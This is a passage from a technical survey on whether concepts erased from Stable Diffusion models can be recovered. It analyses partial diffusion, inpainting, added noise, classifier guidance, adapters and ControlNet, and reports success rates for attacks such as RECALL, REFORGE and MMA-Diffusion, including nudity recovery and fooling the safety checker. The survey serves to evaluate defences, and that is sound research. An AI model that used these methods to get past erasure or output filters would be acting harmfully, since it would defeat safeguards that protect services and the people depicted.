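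Later work measured this kind of recovery more directly. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) extended the idea to learned embeddings and inverted latents, and found that erased concepts often return from them. Lu and colleagues included giving the model a picture, or part of one, as one of several tests.

They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, for ten objects (including church, parachute and tench) and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. In their version, called diffusion completion, the base model ran 5 or 10 of the 50 steps. The table shows the percentage of finished images in which a classifier recognised the concept. When the base model ran all 50 steps, the figure was 78.0 percent.

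| Method | Concept's name alone | After 5 base-model steps | After 10 base-model steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

With evenly spaced steps on the usual schedule, ᾱ_t is roughly 0.015 after 5 steps and 0.04 after 10, so the picture's weight is only about 0.12 and 0.2, respectively. ESD's objective implied that an erased model might finish a nearly complete image of a church. These models finished many of their erased concepts from far less of the picture, with the erased name still in the prompt.

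Some of the concept came from the base model, which had already laid out the image to suit the prompt. But that layout alone was not enough, because Gradient ascent and Task Vector models received the same kind of unfinished latent and rarely completed the concept. This comparison is not a true negative control, since both methods also damaged unrelated concepts, and their models may still have been able to draw the erased concept but steered away from it when the prompt named it. Running the last 40 steps with an empty prompt would help to show whether the models had lost the concept or were steering away from it.

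The handover is useful as a diagnostic test, but it would be pointless as an attack because anyone who has the base model can use it to draw a church.

### Filling in a hidden region

In inpainting, the user hides part of a picture and the model fills the gap. An ordinary denoiser can do this without special training. If m is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, the sampler combines two latents at every step:

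z_t ← m · z_t(generated) + (1 − m) · z_t(original)

At each step, the sampler replaces the area outside the mask with the original picture, noised to the current level, while the model generates the area inside. Convolutions and self-attention carry information across the border, so the new content can match its surroundings.

The user supplied the visible region, so it isn't evidence of whether the model retains the concept. The hidden region is better evidence if the model generates it from pure noise. Some inpainting tools can instead start from a noised copy of the hidden content, which turns the test back into an image-to-image test.

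Lu and colleagues used the base model to generate 512 by 512 pixel pictures of each concept, then masked a central square of 225 by 225 pixels, about 19 percent of the area. The table gives two scores for the filled pictures. CLIP similarity measures how well the filled square alone matches the concept's name. Classifier accuracy covers the whole picture.

| Method | CLIP similarity inside the mask | Classifier accuracy, whole picture (%) |
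|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5 | 77.7 |
| UCE | 26.9 | 69.1 |
| ESD-x | 26.8 | 69.1 |
| RECE | 26.3 | 68.2 |
| Task Vector | 25.9 | 66.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.8 | 61.7 |
| ESD-u | 23.9 | 68.5 |
| STEREO | 22.7 | 63.8 |

The accuracy column mostly reflects the 81 percent of the picture that the models didn't have to draw. Gradient ascent scores 61.7 percent accuracy, although it completed at most 3.2 percent of the base model's unfinished images.

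The CLIP scores are more useful, but the differences between methods are small compared with their standard deviations of 2.4 to 3.3 points. When the erased models received only the concept's name, their images scored between 19.6 and 24.3, and the classifier recognised the concept in at most 4.4 percent of them. The fills by ESD-u and STEREO score within that CLIP range, though the comparison is rough because it compares a cropped square with whole images.

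ESD-u does better here than its completion score would suggest, possibly because it edits the convolutions and self-attention layers, which carry information from the surrounding image into the gap. Task Vector does worse. Lu and colleagues point out that it withstands learned word vectors but still fills in a recognisable *Starry Night*. However, four-fifths of the painting was already visible, so even a mediocre fill would leave it recognisable.

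The difficulty of the test also depends on the object, because the same square hides more of some objects than others. It might hide a whole golf ball and leave only grass. If the model then filled the gap with a ball, that would be strong evidence that it encodes what a golf ball looks like. On a church, the square might hide only a door and part of a wall, leaving the rest of the building visible. An average over ten objects combines these easy and hard cases.

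### A church with its tower masked

Suppose a photograph shows a stone church from the side, with a mask hiding its tower. The nave, pitched roof, arched windows and some gravestones remain visible. If an erased model fills the gap with a tower, does that show that it still associates churches with towers?

A model trained without any images of churches would probably still draw a plain stone tower with an arched window in the masked area. The sky borders the mask above and the wall borders it below, so the model has to end the building somewhere in between. If the mask leaves the foot of the tower visible, two vertical edges run up into the gap, and the obvious way to continue them is upwards. Self-attention can copy the stone and the arched windows from the nave, and the model would also have learned what castles, town halls and lighthouses look like.

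A tall, narrow mask reveals more because its shape suggests a tower. A wide rectangle that also covers the tower's foot and part of the roof would reveal less. The model could then end the roof with a plain gable, or add a chimney or trees, so a tower would come from the model rather than the input.

Details that the visible part doesn't imply are better evidence than the tower itself. A spire with a cross or a belfry with slatted openings would be stronger evidence than battlements, although other buildings have spires and bells too. How much stronger depends on how often a model that doesn't know churches would draw the same detail. As an invented example, suppose that in 100 attempts such a model drew a tower 60 times and a spire with a cross twice, while the base model, which knows churches, drew them 90 and 40 times. The base model would then be only 1.5 times as likely to draw a tower,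 but 20 times as likely to draw a spire with a cross. Measuring the real rates would require a negative control.

The prompt also complicates the example. Including the word "church" can suggest a church even where the surroundings don't, but in an ESD model it also steers the fill away from one. With an empty prompt, the fill depends only on the surroundings and the model's weights.

### Changing the path of generation

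Lu and colleagues also ran tests in which the erased model received no picture at all. In the simplest, they added random noise during generation. Their version of the DDIM step is

z_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · ẑ_0 + √|1 − ᾱ_{t−1} − η·σ_t²| · ε_θ + η·σ_t · ε

Here ε is fresh Gaussian noise, σ_t is its standard amount at that step, and η scales it (this η is unrelated to ESD's erasure strength). The sampler is deterministic when η = 0 and adds the standard amount of noise when η = 1. Above 1, the latent's noise variance exceeds the level the denoiser was trained for by η(η − 1)·σ_t², as long as the expression inside the absolute value stays positive. They tried six values of η from 1.0 to 1.85, each with four further scalings of the noise, and used CLIP to pick the image closest to the concept from the resulting 24 per prompt. They didn't go above 1.85 because higher values gave visibly noisy pictures.

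They argue that the edit deflects generation from the concept, and that random disturbances let it drift back to more likely images. They support this with a proof sketch that the chance of reaching the concept is above zero. But the sketch assumes that the erased model still carries some signal of the concept, so it can't show that knowledge survived. Gaussian noise can also reach any latent in principle, and a chance above zero may still be negligible, so the argument depends on the measured rates.

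The other test used a classifier. Lu and colleagues say they trained a small network to estimate, from a noisy latent and its step number, whether the latent contained the concept. At every step, they moved the latent in the direction that raised this estimate. The table's percentages for this test come from a third-party summary of their paper on the website Paper Notes. The summary omits ESD-u, and a dash in the table marks a missing figure.

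| Method | Standard random noise | Extra noise, best of 24 | Classifier guidance | Classifier guidance and extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 18.3 | 21.9 | 45.6 | 75.6 |
| ESD-x | 20.6 | 30.7 | 47.8 | 73.3 |
| ESD-u | 13.8 | 27.7 | – | – |
| RECE | – | 13.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Task Vector | – | 11.0 | 30.2 | 35.1 |
| STEREO | – | 1.1 | 5.8 | 20.3 |
| Gradient ascent | – | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

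The first column shows results with standard random noise, an ordinary sampler setting. UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u models generated the erased concept in 14 to 21 percent of these images, compared with 1.0 to 4.4 percent under the deterministic sampler. An evaluation that uses only the deterministic sampler can therefore make an erasure look much more complete than it is.

Extra noise raised these rates, but some of the increase comes from choosing the best of 24 images. If each image had an independent 2 percent chance of showing the concept, at least one of 24 would show it 38 percent of the time. Selection can't explain where the concept's appearance came from, however, because choosing one image out of 24 conveys less than 5 bits of information, far too little to specify a church. The added noise contains no church either, so the visual detail has to come from the erased model. This is therefore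 stronger evidence of surviving visual knowledge than a church completed from a photograph.

Classifier guidance recovers the concept more often but gives weaker evidence that the model retained it. The classifier is trained to recognize the concept, and its guidance can change all 16,384 numbers in the latent of a 512×512-pixel picture at each step, so some of the recovered appearance may come from the classifier. It can't have supplied the whole concept, because the gradient ascent models produced the concept in no more than 3.7 percent of images with the same guidance.

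### How the erasure methods rank

UCE and ESD-x regenerated the erased concept the most in nearly every test, while gradient ascent regenerated little of it except in the whole-picture inpainting score. The ranking of the methods in between varied from test to test. An automated search for adversarial prompts succeeded 7.2 percent of the time against RECE, which trains against adversarial embeddings, compared with 26.8 percent against UCE. RECE's extra protection against text didn't extend to the base model's unfinished latents, from which it completed the concept almost as often as ESD-x.

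A single test would have given a misleading picture of either Task Vector or STEREO. The handover recovered the concept in only 2.4 and 6.1 percent of Task Vector's images, but classifier guidance recovered it in 30.2 percent. STEREO did well with 5 base-model steps and with classifier guidance alone, but about a fifth of its images showed the concept when the base model ran 10 steps or when extra noise was added to the guidance.

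The ranking also depends on how long each method trained. Lu and colleagues ran ESD for 200 steps, while the original ESD paper used 1,000, so a fully trained ESD model might resist recovery better than theirs. They ran gradient ascent for at most 60 steps because longer training ruins the model's other abilities.

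## Image-prompt adapters and structural controls added to an erased model

A picture can enter a diffusion model as a noised latent or through an add-on, a separately trained network that feeds information from the picture into the denoiser's layers. An erased model usually accepts add-ons made for its base model, because erasure changes the weights but not the arrangement of the layers. If a model that had churches erased then draws one, the church may have come from the model's own weights, the supplied picture or the add-on's weights.

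### How an image-prompt adapter works

An image-prompt adapter lets a picture serve as a prompt. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a widely used one, *IP-Adapter*, for Stable Diffusion 1.5. CLIP's image encoder reduces the reference image to a single vector that summarises its content and style. A small projection network then turns this vector into four vectors of 768 numbers each, the same length as the vectors for prompt tokens.

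The adapter then adds a second attention calculation to each of the denoiser's 16 cross-attention layers:

output = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V + λ · softmax(Q·K′ᵀ / √d) · V′

The first term is the ordinary text attention. In the second term, two new matrices, W′_K and W′_V, convert the four image vectors into keys K′ and values V′. Both terms use the same queries Q. The weight λ (unrelated to the λ in UCE's formula) sets the strength of the image prompt, and λ = 0 restores the original model.

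Ye and colleagues trained only the new matrices and the projection network, 22 million parameters in total, on about 10 million captioned images. They kept the denoiser, which has roughly 860 million parameters, fixed. They initialized W′_K and W′_V as copies of the base model's text matrices to speed up training. They also left out the text, the image or both for some training examples, so that guidance can amplify an image prompt as it does a text prompt. If the text prompt is empty, guidance amplifies only the image's influence.

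The four vectors describe the photograph as a whole and hold 3,072 numbers, compared with 16,384 in the latent of a 512-pixel picture. Each attention head (one of several parallel copies of the calculation) can give a position only a weighted mixture of four value vectors. The denoiser's queries determine the mixture, so the placement of the tower, roof and windows depends heavily on the denoiser. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the results resemble the reference image in content and style but don't faithfully reproduce its particular subject. A photograph of a village church would therefore tend to produce a similar church rather than the same one.

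They also built a version with 16 vectors, computed from CLIP's features for separate parts of the picture. Its output follows the photograph more closely because these vectors carry some of the layout. The four-vector version is better for testing what an erased model has kept because it supplies less of the information needed to reproduce the concept.

### What an erasure does to the image term

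UCE replaces W_K and W_V, which changes K and V. The second term, which carries the image prompt, depends only on Q, K′ and V′, and UCE doesn't edit the matrices that produce them. Given the same features from the previous layer, this term is identical in the erased and base models.

Those features may differ between the two models, however. If both models start from the same noise, their features match until the first cross-attention layer, where the edited text term may give a different output. That difference affects every later layer, including the queries computed there. It may be large if the prompt contains "church". If the prompt is empty, the difference comes only from UCE's side effect on the empty prompt's vectors, so an image prompt should produce nearly the same picture in both models.

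Other erasures reach the image term in different ways.

| Erasure | What it changes | Effect on the image term |
|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn, text-encoder version | Text encoder | No direct effect, since the adapter has its own image encoder |
| UCE, RECE, MACE | W_K and W_V | No direct effect, but the altered text term can shift later queries |
| ESD-x | All cross-attention matrices | Alters the queries and the matrix that processes the sum of the two terms |
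| ESD-u | Layers outside cross-attention | Alters the features that enter the term and the layers that use its output |
| SalUn, Scissorhands, EraseDiff | Potentially any part of the denoiser | Potentially all of these effects |

ESD's loss doesn't include image prompts, so even ESD-u can weaken them only as a side effect. AdvUnlearn's text-encoder version leaves the base model's denoiser unchanged, so a successful image prompt would reveal nothing new.

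Some adapters send image vectors through the text matrices, W_K and W_V. The style adapter in a later version of *T2I-Adapter* (2023) does this by appending the image vectors to the prompt's vectors. UCE's edit to those matrices then also affects the image vectors, to the extent that they overlap with the erased word's vector, as vectors from a photograph of a church may well do when the erased word is "church".

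Running both kinds of adapter on one UCE model would therefore help to locate the erasure. If churches returned only through IP-Adapter, the edited matrices would probably be blocking them. Each adapter would also need a score on the base model, because the adapters differ in how much of a reference image they convey even without an erasure. Ye and colleagues measured a CLIP similarity between reference images and results of 0.828 for IP-Adapter and 0.648 for the style adapter.

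### Structural controls

Structural controls supply shape rather than a summary of content. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which accepts edge maps, depth maps, sketches, body poses and similar inputs.

These maps convey little about appearance. An edge map of a church can show the tower and the pattern of the windows, but not the colour, stone or lighting. A coarse depth map of a golf ball shows a smooth sphere that could equally be an orange, so the white surface and dimples must come from another source.

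The shape of the generated object is poor evidence that the erased model still knows the concept. *When ControlNet Meets Inexplicit Masks* (2024) reports that an ordinary ControlNet follows an outline closely even when the outline is degraded. If the edge map contains a steeple, a steeple in the same place in the output is copied from the map. Surface detail is more informative, but a ControlNet has much more capacity than IP-Adapter to supply some of that detail itself.

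To build one, Zhang and colleagues freeze the denoiser and copy its 12 encoder blocks and its middle block, 13 of the 25 blocks in total. They then train the copy to use the map. For a single block, the calculation is

y = F(x; Θ) + Z_2(F(x + Z_1(m); Θ_c))

F(x; Θ) is the original block applied to the features x, Θ_c contains the copy's weights, and m is the encoded map. Z_1 and Z_2 are small convolutions whose weights start at zero, so the add-on has no effect when training begins. In the full model, the copy's outputs are added to the features that the denoiser's encoder passes to its decoder.

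ControlNet's copy of the denoiser's encoder receives the noisy latent as well as the control map. *ControlNet-XS* (2023) points out that this copy inherits a representation that can generate images by itself. The copy is also large. One ControlNet variant in Ye and colleagues' comparison has 361 million trainable parameters, about 42 percent as many as the denoiser.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a ControlNet interprets shapes using knowledge in the weights it copies from the base model. They left half of the training prompts empty so that the ControlNet would learn to recognise objects from the map alone. Given a sketch and no prompt, the full version produced suitable pictures. A lighter version, which replaced each copied block with a single convolution layer, failed with either no prompt or a vague one. A third version kept the copy but started the connecting convolutions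 at random values. It did about as badly as the lighter one, which they attribute to training destroying the copy's pretrained weights. The evidence is limited to batches of six images per setting.

A ControlNet trained on the base model contains a slightly retrained copy of part of that model's denoiser, so attaching it to an erased model brings back weights that never went through the erasure. These include cross-attention layers, which receive the text prompt. If someone types "church" into a UCE model with such a ControlNet attached, the word passes through the denoiser's edited matrices and also through the copy's matrices, which UCE never edited. Part of the word's old effect could return even if the control map showed nothing like a church. AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, so it would not leave this gap, provided that the copy also received the edited encoder's vectors.

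The copy has no decoder blocks in this arrangement, so the erased model's decoder still has to turn the combined features into a prediction. An erasure method that damaged the decoder's ability to generate churches might therefore resist a ControlNet better than UCE would.

### Where the knowledge comes from

An add-on trained on the base model is a second source of knowledge about the concept. Its training images probably included churches, and it was trained to make the base model draw them. If an erased model draws a church with the add-on's help, that alone doesn't show that the erased weights kept the concept. The same doubt applied to the cat vector that Shi and colleagues took from the base model and added to erased models.

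Some evidence suggests that small adapters rely on the model they are attached to. Ye and colleagues attached one trained adapter to three community models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5, without retraining it. With Anything v4, an anime model, the results came out in anime style. The adapter had been trained on a different model, so that style must have come largely from Anything v4's own weights. *T2I-Adapter* claims more generally that a small adapter learns to map control signals onto the model's internal knowledge and doesn't learn new generation abilities.

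If that is right, a church drawn through a small adapter would be fairly good evidence that the erased model still encodes churches. But the claim explains the adapter's design and was not tested on models that lack a concept. Anime style also differs from an object, because an adapter could supply features such as "steeple, pointed windows, grey stone" while the model supplied only the drawing style. The claim is harder to extend to ControlNet, which starts with a copy of more than half of the denoiser's blocks.

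### Published tests

Experiments could settle much of this, but hardly anyone has published them. *M-ErasureBench* covers text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reviews prompt-search attacks, inpainting and partial diffusion. Neither includes image-prompt adapters or structural controls. In *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used IP-Adapter's weights to train an erasure, but they measured robustness mainly with prompts and learned word vectors.

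*Mind the Trojan Horse* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2025) reports one partial exception for image-prompt adapters. With an adapter attached, ESD-u made a concept appear less often, but the concept returned more often as the image prompt's weight, λ, increased. This rise doesn't show where the concept came from. A higher λ strengthens the image term, which should bring the concept back more often whether the adapter activates knowledge that survived erasure or supplies the missing features itself.

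There appear to be no published figures for ControlNet on an erased model, so only its architecture supports the expectation that it would restore part of what a text-based erasure removed.

### A control for the add-on's contribution

A useful control would keep the add-on from learning the concept. For an image-prompt adapter, researchers could remove churches from the training images and train a new adapter on the erased model, initializing W′_K and W′_V from that model's matrices instead of the base model's. They would then supply photographs of churches. CLIP's image encoder would still have been trained on images of churches, but the adapter would never have learned to turn a church photograph into features that make a denoiser draw one.

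The result would need two comparisons. The first repeats the procedure on the base model, which can draw churches. If the base model draws none from the photographs, an adapter trained without churches can't convey them, and the erased model's failure to draw one isn't evidence of erasure. The second is a negative control, a model trained without churches, with its own adapter trained in the same way. It would show how often a model can produce a church from a photograph and general knowledge of buildings alone.

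Suppose the base model draws a church from 70 percent of the photographs and the negative control from 15 percent. A score of 60 percent for the erased model would indicate that much of its knowledge of churches survived, while 18 percent would be little evidence of that. If the standard adapter then raised the erased model's score from 18 to 60 percent, most of the increase would probably come from what the adapter had learned about churches. The classifier should not be CLIP, because the adapter's input comes from a CLIP encoder, and the classifier and encoder may share errors.

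The standard adapter can't simply be attached to the negative control, because a model trained separately would have different internal features. Ye and colleagues report successful transfers only between closely related versions of Stable Diffusion. Training the control is also the expensive part of the experiment, since it requires building a full image generator from scratch. Training two small models, one with churches and one without, would cost far less, but the result might not carry over to larger models.

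Part of the control experiment is already practical for ControlNet, since Zhang and colleagues trained one on 200,000 images in five days with a single consumer graphics card. Researchers could build a ControlNet from the erased model's encoder, train it on images without churches, and compare it with a standard ControlNet on the same erased model and edge maps. If the standard version produced far more churches, that would suggest that some of the information about churches came from the ControlNet itself.

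With UCE, researchers could check this more quickly by also applying the edit to the W_K and W_V matrices inside the ControlNet. If the prompt "church" then stopped producing churches, that would show the word had been taking effect through the ControlNet's unedited copies of those matrices.

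## Attacks that combine an image with a text prompt

People who upload a picture to an image generator usually type a prompt as well. An attacker can give both to an erased model and adjust at least one of them to bring the erased concept back. The attacks on erased models described here adjust the picture and leave the prompt unchanged, including the erased concept's name. The picture enters the model as a noised latent, as in ordinary image-to-image generation.

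### Erased weights and output filters

A service can try to keep a concept out of its images by rejecting certain prompts, erasing the concept from the model's weights, or checking each finished image with a filter. An attack may target any of these defenses, and its success against one is weak evidence that it would work against the others.

Suppose a service has erased churches from its image generator and also runs a church detector on every finished image. An attack on the erased weights succeeds when the model draws a church, even if the detector then blocks the image. An attack on the detector succeeds when the detector lets a church through. Because this second attack needs a model that already draws churches, its success is not evidence of what an erasure left behind.

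*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023; presented at CVPR 2024) is the best-known early attack using both inputs. Its text part targets prompt filters, and its image part targets the checker that inspects finished pictures. Stable Diffusion's checker converts a picture into a CLIP vector, compares it with stored vectors for unwanted concepts, and blacks out the picture if any similarity is too high. The image part alters an uploaded picture so that the edited result passes this check. Yang and colleagues assumed white-box access for open models and black-box access for online services.

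MMA-Diffusion distinguishes the safety checker from concept erasure and says that its attack could also be applied to models with erased concepts. Later papers often blur the distinction. Kim and Qi, for example, list MMA-Diffusion among the attacks on concept erasure and its prompts among the benchmarks for robust erasure. The prompts can test erasure because anyone can run them on an erased model, but the image part of the attack was built to fool a safety checker.

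*Dark Miner* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates for the image part of the attack against models with nudity erased: 96.0 percent for ESD, 94.7 percent for UCE and 19.9 percent for SalUn, compared with 97.1 percent for the base model. The high rates for ESD and UCE may have nothing to do with the image, because these erasures had little effect even on ordinary prompts. Those prompts produced nudity in 42.8 percent of the ESD model's images and 36.5 percent of the UCE model's, compared with 49.1 percent of the base model's.

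### An attack with access to the weights

*Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RECALL, which attacks the erased model directly with an image and a text prompt. The attack requires white-box access to the erased model and a reference image that shows the concept, but it doesn't need the base model.

The tests covered ten erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, RECE, MACE, AdvUnlearn, DoCo, ConceptPrune, Forget-Me-Not, SPM and Receler. Of the methods not yet described in this report, ConceptPrune removes selected neurons from the denoiser, Forget-Me-Not redirects the denoiser's attention, SPM and Receler add small trained modules, and DoCo uses adversarial training.

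On average, RECALL brought back parachutes in 97.0 percent of cases, churches in 73.4 percent and Van Gogh's style in 97.4 percent. UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box search for altered prompts, reached 59.8, 62.4 and 97.2 percent on the same three concepts. Pham and colleagues' learned word vector reached 60.4 percent on parachutes. On one set of nudity prompts, RECALL reached 80.8 percent and UnlearnDiffAtk 63.9 percent. The image therefore made a large difference for parachutes but almost none for Van Gogh's style, where altered prompts already worked nearly every time.

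The attack also worked on newer base models. After UCE had erased churches, the attack succeeded in 92 percent of cases on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 94 percent on version 2.1, compared with 68 percent on version 1.4.

Liu and colleagues also tested simpler combinations of inputs, which help show what each input contributes. The table gives the average success rate (%) across all ten methods and the individual rates for ESD and UCE.

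| Concept and erasure | Prompt alone | Picture alone | Prompt and random-noise picture | Prompt and reference picture | Prompt and adjusted picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute, average | 19.0 | 83.2 | 15.4 | 69.2 | 97.0 |
| Parachute, ESD | 4 | 20 | 4 | 94 | 100 |
| Parachute, UCE | 2 | 90 | 2 | 60 | 96 |
| Church, average | 26.4 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 34.6 | 73.4 |
| Church, ESD | 16 | 4 | 0 | 46 | 96 |
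| Church, UCE | 6 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 68 |
| Van Gogh, average | 59.6 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 37.2 | 97.4 |
| Van Gogh, ESD | 26 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 92 |
| Van Gogh, UCE | 98 | 0 | 38 | 74 | 100 |

RECALL (last column) has an advantage because it can make several attempts for each prompt, stopping as soon as the concept appears, while the simpler inputs apparently got one. If attempts were independent and all prompts equally difficult, five attempts with the unadjusted reference picture would bring the parachute average to about 97 percent, the same as RECALL's. The same calculation gives about 62 percent for churches and 77 percent for Van Gogh's style, both below RECALL's scores. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, but adjusting the picture may have added little for parachutes. The comparison with UnlearnDiffAtk is fairer because that attack also searches repeatedly.

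### An attack through the ordinary interface

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed only black-box access in *REFORGE*. The attacker can submit a picture and a prompt to the erased model and see the result, and can prepare the picture with a separate public model. The researchers tested six erasure methods and allowed each attack ten images from the erased model per case. The table shows the percentage of 45 parachute prompts that succeeded. The text attacks were SneakyPrompt, Ring-A-Bell and the text part of MMA-Diffusion.

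| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Best text attack | Ordinary prompt and adjusted picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 15.6 | 44.4 | 93.3 |
| UCE | 6.7 | 20.0 | 71.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.4 | 6.7 | 57.8 |
| DoCo | 46.7 | 64.4 | 91.1 |
| MACE | 6.7 | 17.8 | 11.1 |
| ConceptPrune | 95.6 | 100.0 | 97.8 |

On average, REFORGE succeeded 70.4 percent of the time, compared with 39.3 percent for the best single text attack. ConceptPrune shouldn't really count towards either average, because its model still generated parachutes for nearly every ordinary prompt. Without ConceptPrune, the averages are 64.9 and 27.1 percent.

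Text attacks can miss ways to recover an erased concept, and AdvUnlearn is the clearest example. It trains against altered prompts and held all three text attacks to a success rate of 6.7 percent or less, but the adjusted picture succeeded in 57.8 percent of cases. AdvUnlearn's text-encoder version changes only the text encoder, and a picture reaches the denoiser without passing through it.

The picture helped much less with the other concepts. For Van Gogh's style, REFORGE averaged 75.0 percent, compared with 71.2 for the ordinary prompt alone. For nudity, it averaged 66.6 percent, compared with 58.6 for the best text attack and 47.7 for ordinary prompts.

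Zou and colleagues did not test the adjusted picture without a prompt. Their main comparison also lacks an unadjusted picture, so it can't separate the effect of the adjustment from that of showing the model a parachute. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, an ordinary reference picture with the prompt succeeded in 94 percent of cases for ESD and 60 percent for UCE, not far from REFORGE's 93.3 and 71.1 percent. The two studies used different pictures and settings, but the similarity suggests that much of REFORGE's success may come from the picture's content alone.

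All six erased models were edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is public. An attacker targeting a commercial service may not know its base model, and a public substitute might resemble the service's model much less than Stable Diffusion 1.4 resembled these six.

### Does the prompt add anything?

For parachutes, adding the prompt usually weakened the attack. The reference picture succeeded 83.2 percent of the time alone and 69.2 percent with the prompt. In these cases, the combined attack is no better evidence that the concept survived erasure than the picture alone, which may have supplied the parachute.

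These averages combine opposite results for ESD and UCE. With ESD, the prompt alone succeeded in 4 percent of cases for parachutes and the picture alone in 20 percent. If the two had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded in about 23 percent of cases, but together they succeeded in 94 percent. For churches, the expected rate was 19 percent and the observed rate was 46 percent. With UCE, adding the prompt reduced the picture's success rate from 90 to 60 percent for parachutes and from 20 to 8 percent for churches.

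The two methods' objectives may explain this. UCE's substitute for the erased name pulls the picture towards something else, whereas ESD's push away from the concept should nearly vanish once the latent clearly shows a parachute. If ESD's null-text prediction drifted during training, attacking with the picture alone would also work poorly. The rest of the prompt could then help by describing a suitable scene, such as a person hanging below something in the sky.

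A simple test would be to keep the picture and the scene description but replace the word "parachute" with "object". If the ESD model still drew parachutes in about 94 percent of cases, most of the prompt's effect would come from the scene description. A sharp drop would mean that the erased name still has some of its old effect when the picture already shows a parachute.

The table doesn't include picture-alone scores for the base model, which are needed to interpret the other picture-alone scores. The picture alone never produced Van Gogh's style, even in the UCE model, which still produced it for 98 percent of ordinary prompts, so the zero reflects the test more than the erasure. Each concept also had only one main reference picture, and a different picture of a parachute or church might have given quite different scores.

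### Where the concept comes from

The combined attacks may work because the reference image supplies the concept and the prompt determines the scene around it. Both attacks start from an image that shows the concept, and the parachute image succeeded without a prompt. Replacing the image with random noise gave lower average scores than using the prompt alone, so using the image input isn't enough to bring the concept back. The prompt clearly affects the result too. RECALL's successful parachute images had CLIP scores of 28.7 to 31.1 for similarity to their prompts, depending on the erasure method, compared with 31.6 for the base model. However, these scores can't separate the effect of the scene from that of the concept, because the prompt names the parachute and drawing one raises the score.

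Liu and colleagues argue instead that the two inputs together reactivate knowledge stored in the model. They found that images from successful RECALL attacks were more varied than those generated from the reference image alone and about as varied as those generated from text prompts. They reason that the results would look alike if the attack merely copied the reference image.

This is weak evidence, because the prompts varied while the picture-alone runs repeated a single picture. A model that copied the same canopy over a beach, a city and a desert would also produce varied images. Stronger evidence would be canopies that differ in ways that neither the picture nor the prompt implies.

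RECALL still succeeded in 92 to 96 percent of cases for ESD and 66 to 72 percent for UCE when the church reference was replaced with three other pictures of churches. Zou and colleagues also found that REFORGE worked with several reference images. These checks rule out dependence on a single reference picture, but every reference showed the concept and could have supplied it. A picture of a barn, adjusted in the same way, would be a better control. If it led an erased model to draw churches, the steeples and pointed windows would have to come largely from the model's weights.

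The results for Van Gogh's style give better support for reactivation. In the ESD model, the prompt alone produced the style in 26 percent of images, and the unadjusted picture alone produced it in none. Combining the prompt with the unadjusted picture produced it in 10 percent, while combining it with the adjusted picture produced it in 92 percent. Style also depends heavily on fine brushwork, which noise hides sooner than layout, so the picture probably supplied less of the concept than a picture of a parachute would. This evidence is weaker because Liu and colleagues counted an image as a success if Van Gogh was anywhere among the classifier's top ten labels, and because they did not test the adjusted picture without a prompt.

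The MACE results are hard to explain by copying alone. REFORGE's adjusted pictures brought parachutes back in 5 of 45 cases with MACE and 42 of 45 with ESD. If the pictures contained everything needed to draw a parachute, they should have worked more evenly across the two methods, unless MACE's response to the prompt overrode them. RECALL, which uses the erased model's weights, succeeded on parachutes in at least 88 percent of cases for every method it was tested on, including MACE. The weights affect whether an attack works, but they could do so either by supplying the parachute's appearance or by letting the model reproduce what the picture already shows.

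Attacks that used altered prompts or learned word vectors, without an image, got the models to generate parachutes again in about 60 percent of cases on average. These inputs carry little visual detail, so many of these models must still hold a good deal of knowledge about parachutes. The combined attacks could draw on this knowledge, but their success rates don't measure how much of it they used.

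## Starting noise found by inverting a picture

If an erased model draws a church from a noised photograph of one, the church may not come from the model's weights, because the input still contains part of the photograph. Starting noise can have the same problem, even when it looks Gaussian. Researchers usually find it by inverting a picture of a church, and the calculation can carry traces of that picture into the noise. If the noise contained no such traces, a church drawn from it should come from the weights.

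### Running the sampler backwards

A deterministic DDIM step turns the latent z_t into the slightly cleaner z_{t−1}. Solving the same equation for z_t gives the exact relation in the other direction:

z_t = a_t · z_{t−1} + b_t · ε_θ(z_t, t, c)

where a_t = √(ᾱ_t / ᾱ_{t−1}) and b_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t) − a_t · √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}).

Inversion begins with z_0, the encoded picture, and works up to the noisiest latent. But the relation is circular, because the denoiser on the right-hand side needs z_t as its input, and z_t is the unknown. Standard DDIM inversion gives the denoiser the latent it already has:

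ε_θ(z_t, t, c) ≈ ε_θ(z_{t−1}, t, c)

The resulting error in z_t is b_t times the difference between these two predictions. b_t is 0.07 for a small step from ᾱ = 0.50 to 0.45, and 0.37 for a large step from 0.50 to 0.25. The two latents are also further apart in the large step, so their predictions probably differ more. The next step starts from a slightly wrong latent and adds its own error. *FreeInv* (2025) traces flawed reconstructions to this mismatch, which builds up from step to step until the denoising path no longer matches the inversion path. Distortion gets worse with fewer steps, according to *Schedule Your Edit* (2024). Strong guidance can also make it worse.

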